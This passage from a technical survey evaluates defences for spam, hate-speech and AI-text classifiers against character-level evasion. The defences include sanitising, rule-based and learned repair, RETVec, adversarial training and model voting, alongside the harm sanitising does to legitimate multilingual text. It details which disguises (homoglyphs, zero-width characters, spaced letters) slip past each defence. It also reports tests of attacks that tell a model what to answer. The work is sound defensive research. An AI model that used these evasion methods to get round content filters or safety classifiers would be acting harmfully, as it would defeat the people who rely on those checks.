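| SMS Shield | 42.7% | 51.4% | 8.7 |
| Mezo | 41.2% | 47.3% | 6.1 |
| LSTM | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0 |
| ngadou_bert | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0 |
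| SVM | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0 |

A sanitiser doesn't help the LSTM, ngadou_bert or the SVM against an attacker who picks the best method, because the most damaging attack on each was already a visible edit, which passes through the sanitiser. It makes little difference for Mezo, but it does help BERT and fastText. An attacker could get 58.7% of spam past the unprotected BERT but only 5.9% past it after sanitising. How much a sanitiser helps against an attacker who switches methods therefore depends on how well the model already handles misspellings.

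Homoglyphs missing from the sanitiser's list and text hidden by formatting also pass through the sanitiser, and readers may not notice either. The objection overlooks these attacks because it assumes that visible edits are the only alternative.

#### What visible edits cost the attacker

Visible edits seem to reduce readability only slightly. Pruthi and colleagues showed people 50 altered reviews that had fooled the model and 50 unchanged ones. The sentiment was clear in 48 of the altered reviews and 49 of the unchanged ones. Kahu and Ahuja showed their altered tweets to classmates in an informal check during a presentation, and all agreed that the hateful meaning had survived. For synonyms, the only evidence is a computed score of 0.92 for similarity in meaning, where identical texts would score 1.

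None of these studies measured whether readers trusted the altered messages. A person may understand "your acc ount is locked" and still doubt that a bank wrote it. That doubt probably matters less for an advertisement, whose readers already know that a stranger sent it. Salman and colleagues don't report asking anyone whether their altered messages were believable.

Mezo let through 10.4% of unaltered spam and 52.7% of spam with split words, about five times as much. Splitting words would therefore bring spammers more responses unless the loss of trust put off more than 80% of the people who would otherwise have responded. For BERT the shares were 1.0% and 5.9%, so the threshold is similar, at 83%, although the 1.0% represents only a handful of messages. One stray space per keyword seems unlikely to put off that many readers, so spammers have good reason to use visible edits even against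 a strong filter, though they would get far fewer messages past BERT than past Mezo.

#### Attackers who try several versions

All these rates are for one type of edit applied to every message, but an attacker can try several types on the same message. The six visible edits each got between 2.8% and 5.9% of spam past BERT. If the attacker used the best of the six for each message, between 5.9% and 24.3% (the sum of the six rates) would get through, depending on how often different edits succeed on the same messages. Salman and colleagues don't report that overlap.

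Khan and Akhil P tested Laya with 34 attacks that mostly added sentences to the text and did not rely on unusual characters alone. With the frozen sanitiser, an average attack succeeded on 18% of items. The best of five randomly chosen attacks succeeded on 49%, and the best of all 34 on 84%, compared with 87% without a sanitiser. With the informed sanitiser, an average attack succeeded on 13% and the best of all 34 on 54%.

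These percentages apply only to attacks that tell a model what to answer, and they assume the attacker always knows which version worked. A spammer may not know this, but a defender who tests a sanitiser with one fixed attack at a time will overestimate its protection against anyone who can keep trying.

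## Methods that repair or tolerate what sanitising misses

Sanitising doesn't change "f r e e", "fr3e" or look-alike characters that aren't on its list. An engineer can add a repair step that guesses the intended words before classification, or build a classifier that still labels text correctly when words are damaged.

### Repair with fixed rules

Some visible edits follow patterns that a program can undo. It can join single letters separated by spaces, as in "f r e e", which probably form one word. It can also shorten "freeeee" and change a 3 between two letters to an e. These rules are guesses, because digits and double letters are common in ordinary messages. Cutting every run of repeated letters to one letter turns "free" into "fre", while cutting only runs of three or more leaves "frree" misspelled.

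Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested such rules on a Polish classifier that flags hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their program replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, rejoins spaced-out letters, collapses repeated ones and changes digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged. They disguised 520 harmful prompts in six ways, measured macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the five categories) and counted how many predictions differed from those on the undisguised prompts.

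| Disguise | Macro F1, no repair | Macro F1, repaired | Changed predictions, no repair | Changed predictions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
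| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The undisguised prompts scored 0.496, so the disguises lowered the score by about 9 points on average, and the rules recovered 6.9 of those points. Collapsing repeated letters helped most. When a prompt combined several disguises, the rules recovered only about half of the loss. Homoglyphs did little harm even without repair, probably because the classifier's training data already contained some.

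Górski and colleagues acknowledge that the test is partly circular, because the rules reverse changes that the researchers made themselves. All the prompts were harmful, so the test cannot show how often the rules would cause a harmless message to be flagged. Changed predictions are a steadier measure than macro F1, because the vulgar category makes up a fifth of macro F1 but contains only four prompts.

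*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a similar program built by Meta. For each word, the program counts the punctuation marks between the first and last letters. If there are too many and the word doesn't resemble a web address, it replaces the marks with spaces and joins neighbouring single letters, so "f.r.e.e" becomes "free". It also has tables for look-alike characters and decorative fonts, and a list of patterns for restoring censored words such as "k***".

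They tested it on hate-speech classifiers that other researchers had repeatedly retrained on examples written to fool them. These are the scores, out of 100, of the classifier trained on all of those examples:

| Change to the text | Without Meta's program | With it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Zero-width characters | 46.9 | 80.4 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 59.3 | 79.1 |
| Decorative fonts | 50.4 | 78.9 |
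| Spaces inserted among letters | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Punctuation inside words | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Typos | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Words split in two | 60.2 | 60.8 |

The three large gains came from operations that ordinary sanitisers already perform. The rules for spaces and punctuation added only about six points each, and the program has no rules for the last three changes.

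Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write disguised hate speech, and let them read the program's code halfway through. On the 98 resulting texts, the program raised the average score of five classifiers only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many of the texts contained misspellings or digits in place of letters. The 1.8-point gain is weak support for their claim that the program's gains are sufficient even against attackers who adapt.

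### Repair with a trained model

Fixed rules can't easily repair "fere", because the letters alone don't show whether the writer meant "free", "fere" or "fare". A trained model can use the rest of the sentence. Pruthi and colleagues, whose one-letter attack halved BERT's accuracy on film reviews, built a word recogniser to run before the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, last letter and a count of the letters between them. A recurrent neural network reads these representations for the whole sentence and predicts the intended words from a vocabulary of 10,000. They trained it on artificially misspelled film reviews.

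The recogniser returns "unknown" for words outside its vocabulary. The study tried three ways of handling such a word: leaving it as written, passing it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing it with a neutral word, "a". The table compares BERT's accuracy with these defences, with an ordinary spell checker, and with adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on both attacked and clean examples.

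| Defence | Clean reviews | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words passed on | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, "a" for unknown words | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The version with the second recogniser got the fewest words wrong, 6.9% in a separate test, against 10.6% for the version that substitutes the neutral word "a". But substituting "a" protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the number of different inputs an attacker can make the classifier receive, divided by the number of misspellings tried. Sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words passed through, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with "a". Fewer distinct inputs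 give an attacker fewer chances to find one that changes the label. This is close to Jones and colleagues' idea of stability.

For swaps of inner letters, this recogniser gives the same guarantee as a sanitiser. Swapping two inner letters of "beautiful" changes neither the end letters nor the letter counts, so the recogniser receives identical input. BERT's accuracy with the neutral-word version was 88.3%, whether or not the text contained such swaps.

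Using the neutral word lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% in a test where BERT judged whether the sentences in each of 200 pairs meant the same thing, because it altered some correctly spelled names. In a spam filter, this could erase the name of a bank that a scammer is impersonating. The recogniser also handles only 66 characters, presumably not including Cyrillic letters, so the text would still need to be sanitised first.

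Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *BitAbuse*, trained a repair model on real disguised text. They extracted 325,580 English sentences from 262,258 emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud, and 26,591 of the sentences (8%) contained visually altered characters. This share is far higher than in the small phishing collection described earlier, but the emails cover only Bitcoin scams and may include many copies of the same message.

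The Character BERT model reads a sentence one character at a time and predicts the original character at each position. It can therefore restore the same symbol to different letters in different words, whereas a lookup table always maps it to the same letter. The next table shows the share of words that each method restored correctly.

| Method | Real disguises | Artificial disguises |
|---|---|---|
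| Lookup table | 55.2% | 33.7% |
| OCR on single characters | 65.3% | 31.8% |
| Spell checker | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | 50.3% |
| Character BERT | 99.8% | 95.3% |

The comparison puts some methods at a disadvantage. The lookup table covered only look-alikes, but many of the disguises were accented letters such as ì, which a fuller sanitiser could reduce to i by stripping the accent. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, sometimes dropped a word, which put every later word in the wrong position. It also refused to process about 13% of the combined dataset because of the text's content.

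Character BERT did well partly because real scammers' disguises are repetitive. The scammers mostly altered vowels, while the artificial disguises varied more. When trained on only 1% of the real sentences, the model still restored 97.0% of words, compared with 53.2% when trained on 1% of the artificial ones. If a scammer switched to unfamiliar characters, its accuracy would probably fall towards the lower figure.

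Lee and colleagues measured how well their model restored words, but not how much spam a classifier then caught. A few wrong letters may not matter in a long email, but one of the model's mistakes turned a disguised "bitcoin" into "rktcoin", which removes a useful clue for detecting spam.

### RETVec and Gmail's spam filter

Google developed RETVec to make classifiers tolerate damaged words. It replaces the tokeniser and the table of learned vectors. As Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, explain, it turns a word into numbers in three steps:

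1. It takes the code points of the word's first 16 characters.
2. It writes each code point as 24 binary digits, giving 16 × 24 = 384 zeros and ones.
3. A small neural network turns these into a vector of 256 numbers.

RETVec encodes each character as the binary digits of its code point, so it needs no vocabulary and no marker for unknown text. Latin e (U+0065) and Cyrillic е (U+0435) differ in three digits, so replacing one Latin e in "free" with the Cyrillic letter changes only three of the 384 values that encode the word. But binary digits don't measure visual similarity, since e and d differ in just one, so the network has to learn which differences to ignore. RETVec's developers trained it to give two versions of a word similar vectors, using words from 157 languages with artificial typos.

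Sentiment classifiers using RETVec averaged 93.6% on Yelp reviews and 92.8% on Amazon reviews in six languages, while the same designs with SentencePiece averaged 92.8% and 89.6%. Bursztein and colleagues also attacked a small BERT model that sorts news articles by topic, using three programs that search for damaging character edits, including the one by Pruthi and colleagues. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time when the model used SentencePiece and 44.8% when it used RETVec. The rate was 45.6% with RETVec's binary digits but not its small network, so the training on typos contributed very little to this result.

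Google (2023) reported that RETVec had improved the spam detection rate of Gmail's classifier "by 38%", cut its false positive rate by 19.4%, and reduced its use of Google's AI chips by 83%. The 38% is the share of the old version's missed spam that RETVec caught in the paper's test on Google's internal data. This raised recall by about 0.51 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.80%. These figures imply that the old version missed about 1.34% of spam and the new one about 0.83%, a large improvement for a filter that already caught nearly 99%.

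Neither source separates spam with unusual characters from other spam, so part of the gain may come from better handling of typos or other languages. Google says RETVec needs no text preprocessing, but the published tests don't compare it with a sanitiser followed by an ordinary tokeniser.

### Training on attacked messages

Adversarial training keeps the tokeniser and changes the training data. Salman and colleagues disguised 10% of their spam messages with all nine of their attacks, added the results to the training set and retrained BERT. They also trained a version on only two attacks (inserted letters and invisible characters) to test whether the model would also tolerate disguises absent from its training data. The table gives the share of spam that each version caught.

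| Spam messages | Ordinary BERT | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Space inside words | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Invisible characters | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The two-attack version came within 2.3 points of the version trained on everything when tested on the five kinds of visible edit absent from its training data. Salman and colleagues take this as evidence that tolerance transfers almost completely between similar edits. But ordinary BERT already caught at least 94.1% of spam with these edits, so there was little room for improvement.

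Homoglyphs are harder to handle. The two-attack version improved by 38.4 points on them even though its training included none, but it was still 19.8 points behind the fully trained version. An inserted letter leaves the rest of the word intact, while a Cyrillic substitute gives the tokeniser a character from another script, and training on insertions helps only partly with homoglyphs.

The results for full training may be too high, because Salman and colleagues give conflicting accounts of where the training examples came from. Their methods section says the test set, but their results section says the training set. If the examples came from the test set, a random 10% of its 5,000 messages would include about 30 of the 300 later used to measure robustness, and the model would have trained on disguised copies of them. The paper states that no examples for the two-attack version came from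 those 300, so its 79.7% is more reliable than the 99.5% for full training.

The other reason is that Salman and colleagues tested the retrained models on disguised messages they had generated earlier, whereas a spammer would look for new edits that fool the retrained model. Pruthi and colleagues searched for new edits after adversarial training and found that it had raised BERT's accuracy against a single edit only from 45.8% to 47.0%. The tasks differ, but the difference in testing probably explains much of the contrast.

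Retraining also raised the false positive rate from 0.30% to 0.82%, or from 15 to 41 of the 5,000 legitimate messages. Salman and colleagues call the increase marginal, but they calculate that if 5% of messages are spam, 86.4% of those flagged by the retrained model would be spam, compared with 94.6% for the ordinary model.

### Voting among several models

A disguise that fools one model may not fool another with a different tokeniser, so Salman and colleagues also combined several models' votes. They compared three rules: flag a message if any model flags it, if more than half do, or only if all do. In the table, the smaller group is fastText, the LSTM and ordinary BERT, and the larger group is all seven models they trained.

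| Models and rule | Unaltered spam | Space inside words | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, any | 99.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 83.4% |
| Three, more than half | 99.2% | 80.1% | 76.8% | 45.4% |
| Three, all | 90.8% | 43.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |
| Seven, any | 99.7% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 85.0% |
| Seven, more than half | 89.0% | 32.9% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Seven, all | 51.0% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.0% |

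Only the "any" rule protects against disguises, because under the other two rules the weak models can outvote or veto the strong one. Replacing ordinary BERT in the group of three with the two-attack version raised detection of homoglyph spam from 83.4% to 88.6% in the paper's table, although the text gives 91.42%.

The "any" rule also produces more false alarms as models are added. Salman and colleagues report false positive rates of 2.86% for three models and 11.36% for seven, or 143 and 568 of the 5,000 legitimate messages. On these figures, the four extra models added 425 false alarms but raised the share of homoglyph spam caught by only 1.6 percentage points.

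Those rates do not fit the rates the paper gives for the individual models. If a group flags whatever any member flags, its false positive rate must be at least that of its worst member and at most the sum of its members' rates. If the individual rates are right, the rate for all seven models should therefore lie between 2.90%, the LSTM's rate, and 6.38%, the sum, but the reported figure is 11.36%. Either the models or test messages differed between the two experiments, or one set of figures is wrong. The "any" rule still produces far more false alarms than BERT alone, which had a rate of 0.30%.

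One poor model can cause most of a group's false positives. A group of seven public models had a false positive rate of 13.90%, and one of them, ngadou_bert, had a rate of 13.02% by itself.

Sanitising would make stricter voting more practical. Salman and colleagues suggest the "more than half" or "all" rule for banking messages, but with three models, the "more than half" rule catches only 45.4% of spam with homoglyphs. If a sanitiser restored the text completely, the rule would catch 99.2%, the same as for unaltered spam. It would still catch only 80.1% of spam with split words.

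### How the methods compare with sanitising

| Method | What it handles | Cost for each message | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitising | Characters that its rules cover | Table lookups | None |
| Rule-based repair | Spaced-out letters, repeats and some digit swaps | Small | None |
| Word recogniser | Misspellings of words it knows | One small extra network | Once, then reusable with other classifiers |
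| Character BERT | Look-alikes similar to those in its training data | One extra BERT-type model | Pairs of disguised and restored sentences |
| RETVec | Typos and unfamiliar characters, imperfectly | Lower than before in Gmail | A new classifier |
| Adversarial training | Disguises similar to those in its training data | None | Again when a new kind of disguise appears |
| Voting | Disguises that fool only some models | Running every model | Several classifiers |

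Bitton and colleagues point out that when a new disguise appears, an engineer can add a rule by writing and testing one function, whereas retraining means collecting examples, training the model and deploying it again. Their program processed about 77 texts a second on one server, and they avoided rules that need knowledge of words because these would have been too slow. They recommend rules for changes to characters and retraining for changes to meaning.

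Deleting zero-width characters works much better than retraining a classifier to handle them. On HateCheck, a separate set of hate-speech tests, these characters cut the score of Meta's most thoroughly retrained classifier from 49.5 to 0.6, and removing them restored it to 49.5. Full adversarial training did not help Salman and colleagues' BERT either. It caught 94.9% of spam with invisible characters before the training and 94.6% after.

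### Sanitising and adversarial training together

Sanitising should close the 19.8-point homoglyph gap for every look-alike in its table. If folding restores a message exactly, the two-attack version of BERT receives ordinary spam, of which it catches 99.7%. If folding misses the characters, the model's own tolerance still lets it catch about 79.7%. If folding fully restored half of the disguised messages and did nothing for the rest, detection would be about 0.5 × 99.7 + 0.5 × 79.7 = 89.7%. If it restored nine in ten, detection would be 97.7%.

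Salman and colleagues did not run this experiment, but researchers have tried similar combinations on other tasks. For Meta's hate-speech classifier, which had been retrained on difficult examples, repairing text with look-alikes raised the score from 59.3 to 79.1, recovering about 94% of the loss. The Polish safety classifier had been trained on homoglyphs, and folding removed the 5.5% of changed predictions that remained. The combination also worked for Mady and colleagues' detector of AI-written text, as described earlier.

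All three tests used look-alikes that the folding tables mostly covered, so they support the combination against known characters but not against a spammer who picks characters missing from the table. Folding leaves those characters unchanged, so detection depends on the model's training. If an engineer folds the attacked messages before training, every look-alike in the table turns back into an ordinary letter, and the model learns nothing about homoglyphs from it. The training set would therefore need look-alikes that the table lacks. The test set would need different ones, also missing from the table, to show whether the model had learned to tolerate unfamiliar characters or only the ones it was trained on.

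## What sanitising costs legitimate messages

Most of the results so far concern spam or deliberately altered text. The sanitiser applies the same rules to legitimate text, such as bank codes, customer reviews and messages from friends. The harm depends largely on the language. *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken* warns that a defence that suits English text may not suit a multilingual system.

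### What the operations do to ordinary text

A filter can sanitise a copy of a message for the classifier and deliver the original. The recipient never sees the changes, so those that affect only appearance do little harm. Changes that alter meaning still matter because the classifier processes text that means something different from what the person wrote.

| Legitimate text | Operation | Result | Effect |
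|---|---|---|---|
| Persian کلمه‌ای ("word") | Delete category Cf | کلمهای | Reads as "cabbages" |
| Hindi मेल ("mail") | Delete category Mn | मल ("filth") | Different word |
| Turkish öldü ("died") | NFD, then delete Mn | oldu ("happened") | Different word |
| Vietnamese bẩn ("dirty") and bạn ("friend") | NFD, then delete Mn | ban | Two words merge |
| 3½ stars | NFKC | 31⁄2 stars | Different number |
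| Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | Delete Cf | 🏴 for all three | Three flags merge |
| 😵‍💫 | Delete Cf | 😵💫 | Mostly appearance |
| Hebrew with direction marks | Delete Cf | Same letters, same order | Appearance only |
| Russian РЕСТОРАН ("restaurant") | Fold with the 47-pair table | PECTOPAH | Looks the same, but every code point changes |

#### Persian and the zero-width non-joiner

In Persian, the zero-width non-joiner separates parts of a word without adding a space, for example before a plural ending. The "cabbages" example comes from a WordPress bug report about web addresses, *Automatic removal of "Zero-width non-joiner" in URL*. Removing the character often causes only a misspelling, as in the plural of the Persian word for "text message", which behzadian gives as an example in *Do not use ZWNJ and ZWJ in post name (slug and url)*. But the font-software developer Behdad Esfahbod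 says that removing it makes countless Persian words illegible.

A sanitiser can avoid most of this damage by checking the neighbouring letters. parsitext, a library for processing Persian, removes non-joiners that are duplicated or next to spaces, and keeps those between two Arabic or Persian letters. However, *ZWNJ Confusing Cases* (Al-Zoman, 2008) lists places in Arabic script where the non-joiner has no visible effect, presumably because the letter before it never connects to the next one. A spammer writing in Persian could exploit this small gap by hiding a non-joiner there, since the rule would keep it.

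Deleting a zero-width non-joiner between two Latin letters does little harm. According to UnicodeFYI's *Zero Width Non-Joiner (ZWNJ)*, German typesetters use the character to stop a font from merging letters such as f and l where two parts of a compound word meet. This affects only the word's appearance. An engineer who deletes non-joiners only between Latin letters would therefore repair "free" without changing Persian text.

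#### Vowels and accents

In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, most vowels inside a word are signs attached to a consonant. Unicode puts some of these signs in category Mn and others in Mc, which is for marks that take up space. Deleting Mn characters therefore removes some vowels and keeps others. This turns मेल ("mail") into मल ("filth") and reduces both मैं ("I") and में ("in") to the single consonant म. When set to lower-case text, Hugging Face's BERT code deletes Mn characters by default, so it can damage Hindi before an engineer adds any sanitising.

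The same deletion does much less harm in Arabic, where Mn includes the marks for short vowels. *From Human Annotation to Automation* (2025), a study of Arabic sentiment, removes these marks because writers often omit them and their occasional presence adds unnecessary variation.

Turkish and Vietnamese letters usually reach a classifier as single code points, so deleting combining marks (Unicode category Mn) damages them only if NFD normalisation has first split the letters from their marks. Deleting all non-ASCII characters does more damage, reducing "öldü" to "ld". The Turkish dotless ı survives accent stripping because Unicode gives it no decomposition, but the full confusables table maps it to i. This turns "sık" ("often") into a vulgar word, which an obscenity filter could then flag by mistake.

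#### Fractions, emoji and direction marks

The Unicode Consortium considers NFKC and NFKD most appropriate for restricted domains such as identifiers. Film reviews may include ratings such as 3½ stars, whereas user names rarely need fractions. *Data interference* acknowledges that linguists consider these forms "destructive", yet uses NFKC on Instagram posts from 13 fashion brands so that words in decorative letters count as ordinary words. It suggests recording the original spelling beside each changed word so the change can be reversed.

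NFKC also changes 31 emoji and emoji variants. For example, it turns the trademark sign ™ into the letters TM. An engineer who wants to replace emoji with words should therefore do so before running NFKC, as *Data interference* does.

Many emoji consist of several characters linked by zero-width joiners. The face with spiral eyes, for example, is a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner and a "dizzy" symbol. Deleting the joiner leaves two emoji that suggest much the same feeling. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales lose more. Each is a black flag followed by invisible category Cf characters that spell out a region code, so deleting those characters leaves only a black flag.

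Some sanitising makes emoji easier to analyse. *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* (2026), a study of emoji on Twitter, strips skin tones and variation selector 16 so that different versions of an emoji count as one. Skin tone may matter to the writer, but it rarely changes whether a review is positive.

Hebrew and Arabic writers sometimes need invisible marks to put punctuation or an English name in the right place on the screen. Deleting these marks from the classifier's copy leaves the stored letters in reading order. Converting the text to left-to-right display order, the remedy for reordering attacks, would give the classifier each Hebrew word backwards, so a sanitiser should convert text only where it finds a suspicious override.

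#### Russian words in Latin letters

Folding look-alikes replaces Cyrillic letters in Russian words with Latin ones, much as a homoglyph attack replaces Latin letters in English words with look-alikes. The 47-pair table from *Attacking Only Half the Data* turns хорошо ("good") into "xopoшo", in which only ш is still Cyrillic. It converts every letter of РЕСТОРАН ("restaurant"), but lower-case ресторан keeps its т and н because the table folds only the capital forms of those letters. If the classifier lower-cases the text after folding, it receives two different spellings of the same word.

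No two Russian letters in the table map to the same Latin letter, so different Russian words stay different after folding. A word-counting model trained on folded text could still learn them. A model trained on ordinary Russian would have much more trouble, because its tokeniser has no pieces for words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters.

One solution is to fold only words that contain both Latin and Cyrillic letters. This repairs "frее" and leaves хорошо unchanged, but it misses "рау", which looks like "pay" but is entirely Cyrillic. An engineer could also fold all-Cyrillic words in messages that are otherwise in Latin letters, though this would damage an occasional Russian word in an English message.

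### Emoji and punctuation in sentiment analysis

*FinMoji* (Mahrous, Schneider and Di Pietro, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement of what emoji contribute. It used about 528,000 posts from StockTwits, a social network for investors, to train and test models that predict whether the writer expected a price to rise or fall. All the posts contained emoji. The table gives F1 scores for models trained and tested with the emoji removed or included.

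| Model | Emoji removed | Emoji included |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| FinBERT | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| DistilBERT | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| FinancialBERT | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| CryptoBERT | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| FinTwitBERT | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Removing emoji lowered every model's score by four to six points. But only about 15% of posts on the site contain emoji, so the loss over all posts would be roughly 0.6 to 0.9 points. Mahrous and colleagues retrained each model on text without emoji, so the loss might be larger if a sanitiser were placed in front of an existing model.

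A model can lose emoji even when they are left in the text. Of the six transformers Mahrous and colleagues tested, five had tokenisers that replaced emoji with a marker for unknown text, so the researchers had to convert the emoji into words first. Without that step, 😀 and 😡 may become the same token. Twitter-RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps emoji, and that model did about equally well whether they were left as they were or converted into words.

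*Performance Evaluation of Sentiment Analysis on Text and Emoji Data* (2025) found much smaller effects on tweets. Adding emoji changed accuracy by between +1.0 and −1.1 percentage points in four comparisons. Text alone already gave 97.3% to 99.5% accuracy, leaving little room for improvement. The figures should be read with caution, because one row gives an F-score of 0.996, which is impossible with the reported precision of 0.987 and recall of 0.985 since an F-score cannot be higher than both.

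An emoji's role in its sentence probably explains some of the difference. *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* calls an emoji "substitutive" if it stands where a word expressing an opinion could go, and "additive" otherwise. Removing the emoji from "The food was 😀" removes the opinion, while "The food was great 😀 and cheap" still expresses one without it.

Emoji use also varies by language and community. *Language-Independent Sentiment Labelling with Distant Supervision* (2025) reports that 84% of its Sepedi tweets contained an emoji that expressed sentiment, compared with 60% of its English tweets and 47% of its Setswana tweets. Sepedi and Setswana are closely related languages of southern Africa, so an engineer can't estimate the harm sanitising would do in one language from figures for a related one. The percentages may not hold outside these collections of tweets.

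#### Putting emoji into words

Converting emoji to words is a reasonable compromise when a tokeniser cannot process them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that hate speech detection in Bangla was more accurate when emoji were translated into Bangla than when they were deleted, especially for hate expressed indirectly. Hate speech detection is a different task from sentiment analysis, but both depend on the writer's attitude.

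Results for English tweets are less consistent. In *Best Preprocessing Techniques for Sentiment Analysis*, Magsarjav, Humphries and colleagues (2026) tested 5,120 combinations of cleaning steps in 15 orders, on three collections of 1,255 to 1,655 tweets each. They used four simple classifiers, mainly an SVM. Converting emoji to words helped on some collections but not on others.

An emoji's official name can be misleading. 😂 is named "face with tears of joy", and a program that scores each word separately may count "tears" as negative. A trained model can learn what the whole phrase usually means, just as it can learn that "rocket" is good news on StockTwits.

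#### Emoticons, exclamation marks and apostrophes

The emoticon ":)" and the string "!!!" are ASCII, so most sanitisers keep them. Sentiment programs that also strip punctuation lose them, turning "Great :)" into "Great" and "Fine :(" into "Fine". Magsarjav and colleagues found that keeping symbols helped slightly in all three collections, possibly because people make emoticons from them. Removing punctuation had no consistent effect. Lower-casing was the only cleaning step that consistently gave a large improvement.

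*Sentiment Analysis in SemEval* (2025), a survey of a long-running series of language-processing competitions, also describes the value of removing punctuation as disputed. It found that transformer-based systems used less preprocessing than other approaches, so the small gains and losses in word-counting models may not carry over to them.

Punctuation can also be replaced with a word. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) gives the example of turning "!!!" into the token "multiExclamation", which preserves the emphasis and treats long and short runs of exclamation marks the same way. The survey also shows how deleting digits can do harm, by turning "You are gr8" into "You are gr". It reports an experiment where shortening repeated letters was among the steps that improved an SVM's accuracy on tweets, so one of the repair rules for disguised spam might also help with ordinary reviews.

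Deleting non-ASCII characters can remove apostrophes and obscure negation. Phones and word processors often insert the curly apostrophe, U+2019, and deleting it turns "isn’t" into "isnt". A program that expands "isn't" to "is not" may not match "isnt", and so miss the negation. Replacing curly apostrophes with straight ones before any deletion avoids this.

#### Accuracy on clean text

Careful sanitising does not have to reduce accuracy on ordinary English. In the tests described earlier, neither Meta's program nor Khan and Akhil P's sanitisers lowered accuracy on unaltered text. However, Khan and Akhil P's machine-written items may have contained fewer emoji and odd symbols than real messages.

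Broader cleaning is riskier. Mohammad (2018), in *Is preprocessing of text really worth your time for toxic comment classification?*, tested four models on online comments and found that even basic changes to the text sometimes made the models perform worse.

### The pound sign in text messages

The UCI SMS Spam Collection, a standard test set from 2012, shows how deleting a legitimate symbol might affect a spam filter. The pound sign (U+00A3) is outside ASCII, so deleting non-ASCII characters turns "£900 prize" into "900 prize". Salman and colleagues, who included the collection in their larger dataset, report that 13.4% of its messages are spam.

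The pound sign probably separates spam from legitimate messages in this collection, but partly because of where the messages were collected. Much of the spam came from a British website where people reported unwanted texts, and most of the legitimate messages came from Singapore, where prices are in dollars. A model could therefore learn to treat the pound sign as evidence of spam, and then flag a British bank's message about a £20 payment. Deleting the sign might lower accuracy on the test set but reduce false alarms in Britain.

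Salman and colleagues don't report how often the sign appears in each class or how a filter performs without it. An engineer could count the sign in both classes, then train the same model with and without it and test both versions on legitimate British messages.

The effect also depends on the tokeniser. Many word-counting programs discard symbols, so they would keep only "900" whether or not the text was sanitised. If the tokeniser keeps the sign, there is no reason to delete it during sanitising, since zero-width deletion and the 47-pair table leave it alone.

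### What folding tables do to clean English

Shill and Nandi measured how much unaltered English their folding tables changed. They applied the small table and Unicode's full list to 2,160 clean documents from each of their two collections.

| Collection | Changed by the 47-pair table | Changed by the full list |
|---|---|---|
| RAID | 60 (2.8%) | 330 (15.3%) |
| DetectRL | 17 (0.8%) | 44 (2.0%) |

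With the full list, four of the nine detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged more clean human documents than before, while none did with the small table. Shill and Nandi attribute the increase to the breadth of the full list, which maps many different characters to the same letter and can turn a look-alike of capital I into a lowercase l.

The list may not be the cause in all four cases. The sanitiser that used it also repaired extra spaces, so it must have collapsed whitespace. When Shill and Nandi added whitespace collapsing to the small table, the RoBERTa classifier's false alarms rose. RoBERTa is one of the four detectors, so folding is the more likely cause only for the other three. The published comparison gives the number of detectors affected but not how many more people each one wrongly flagged.

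The 15.3% figure also understates the effect of the complete Unicode procedure, whose rule for the letter "m" would by itself change nearly every English document. Shill and Nandi must therefore have left out the rules for ordinary ASCII letters. Even without those rules, the share of documents changed varied greatly between collections, so neither percentage is a good estimate for text messages.

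### When sanitising prevents false alarms

Some legitimate text already contains zero-width characters, perhaps because the writer copied it from a web page, and these can make a detector wrongly flag it. In Shill and Nandi's test, sanitising cut the share of such documents that the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged from 98.5% to 1.0%. Without sanitising, log-rank wrongly flagged 81% of them and Binoculars 62%.

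This benefit depends on how the detector reacts to unfamiliar characters. The RADAR and RoBERTa detectors flagged none of the human documents with zero-width characters, so sanitising had no false positives to prevent. Unusual characters also made most of the SMS filters tested by Salman and colleagues flag fewer messages. A filter that treats broken words as a sign of spam could behave like the log-likelihood detector, and sanitising would then protect legitimate senders.

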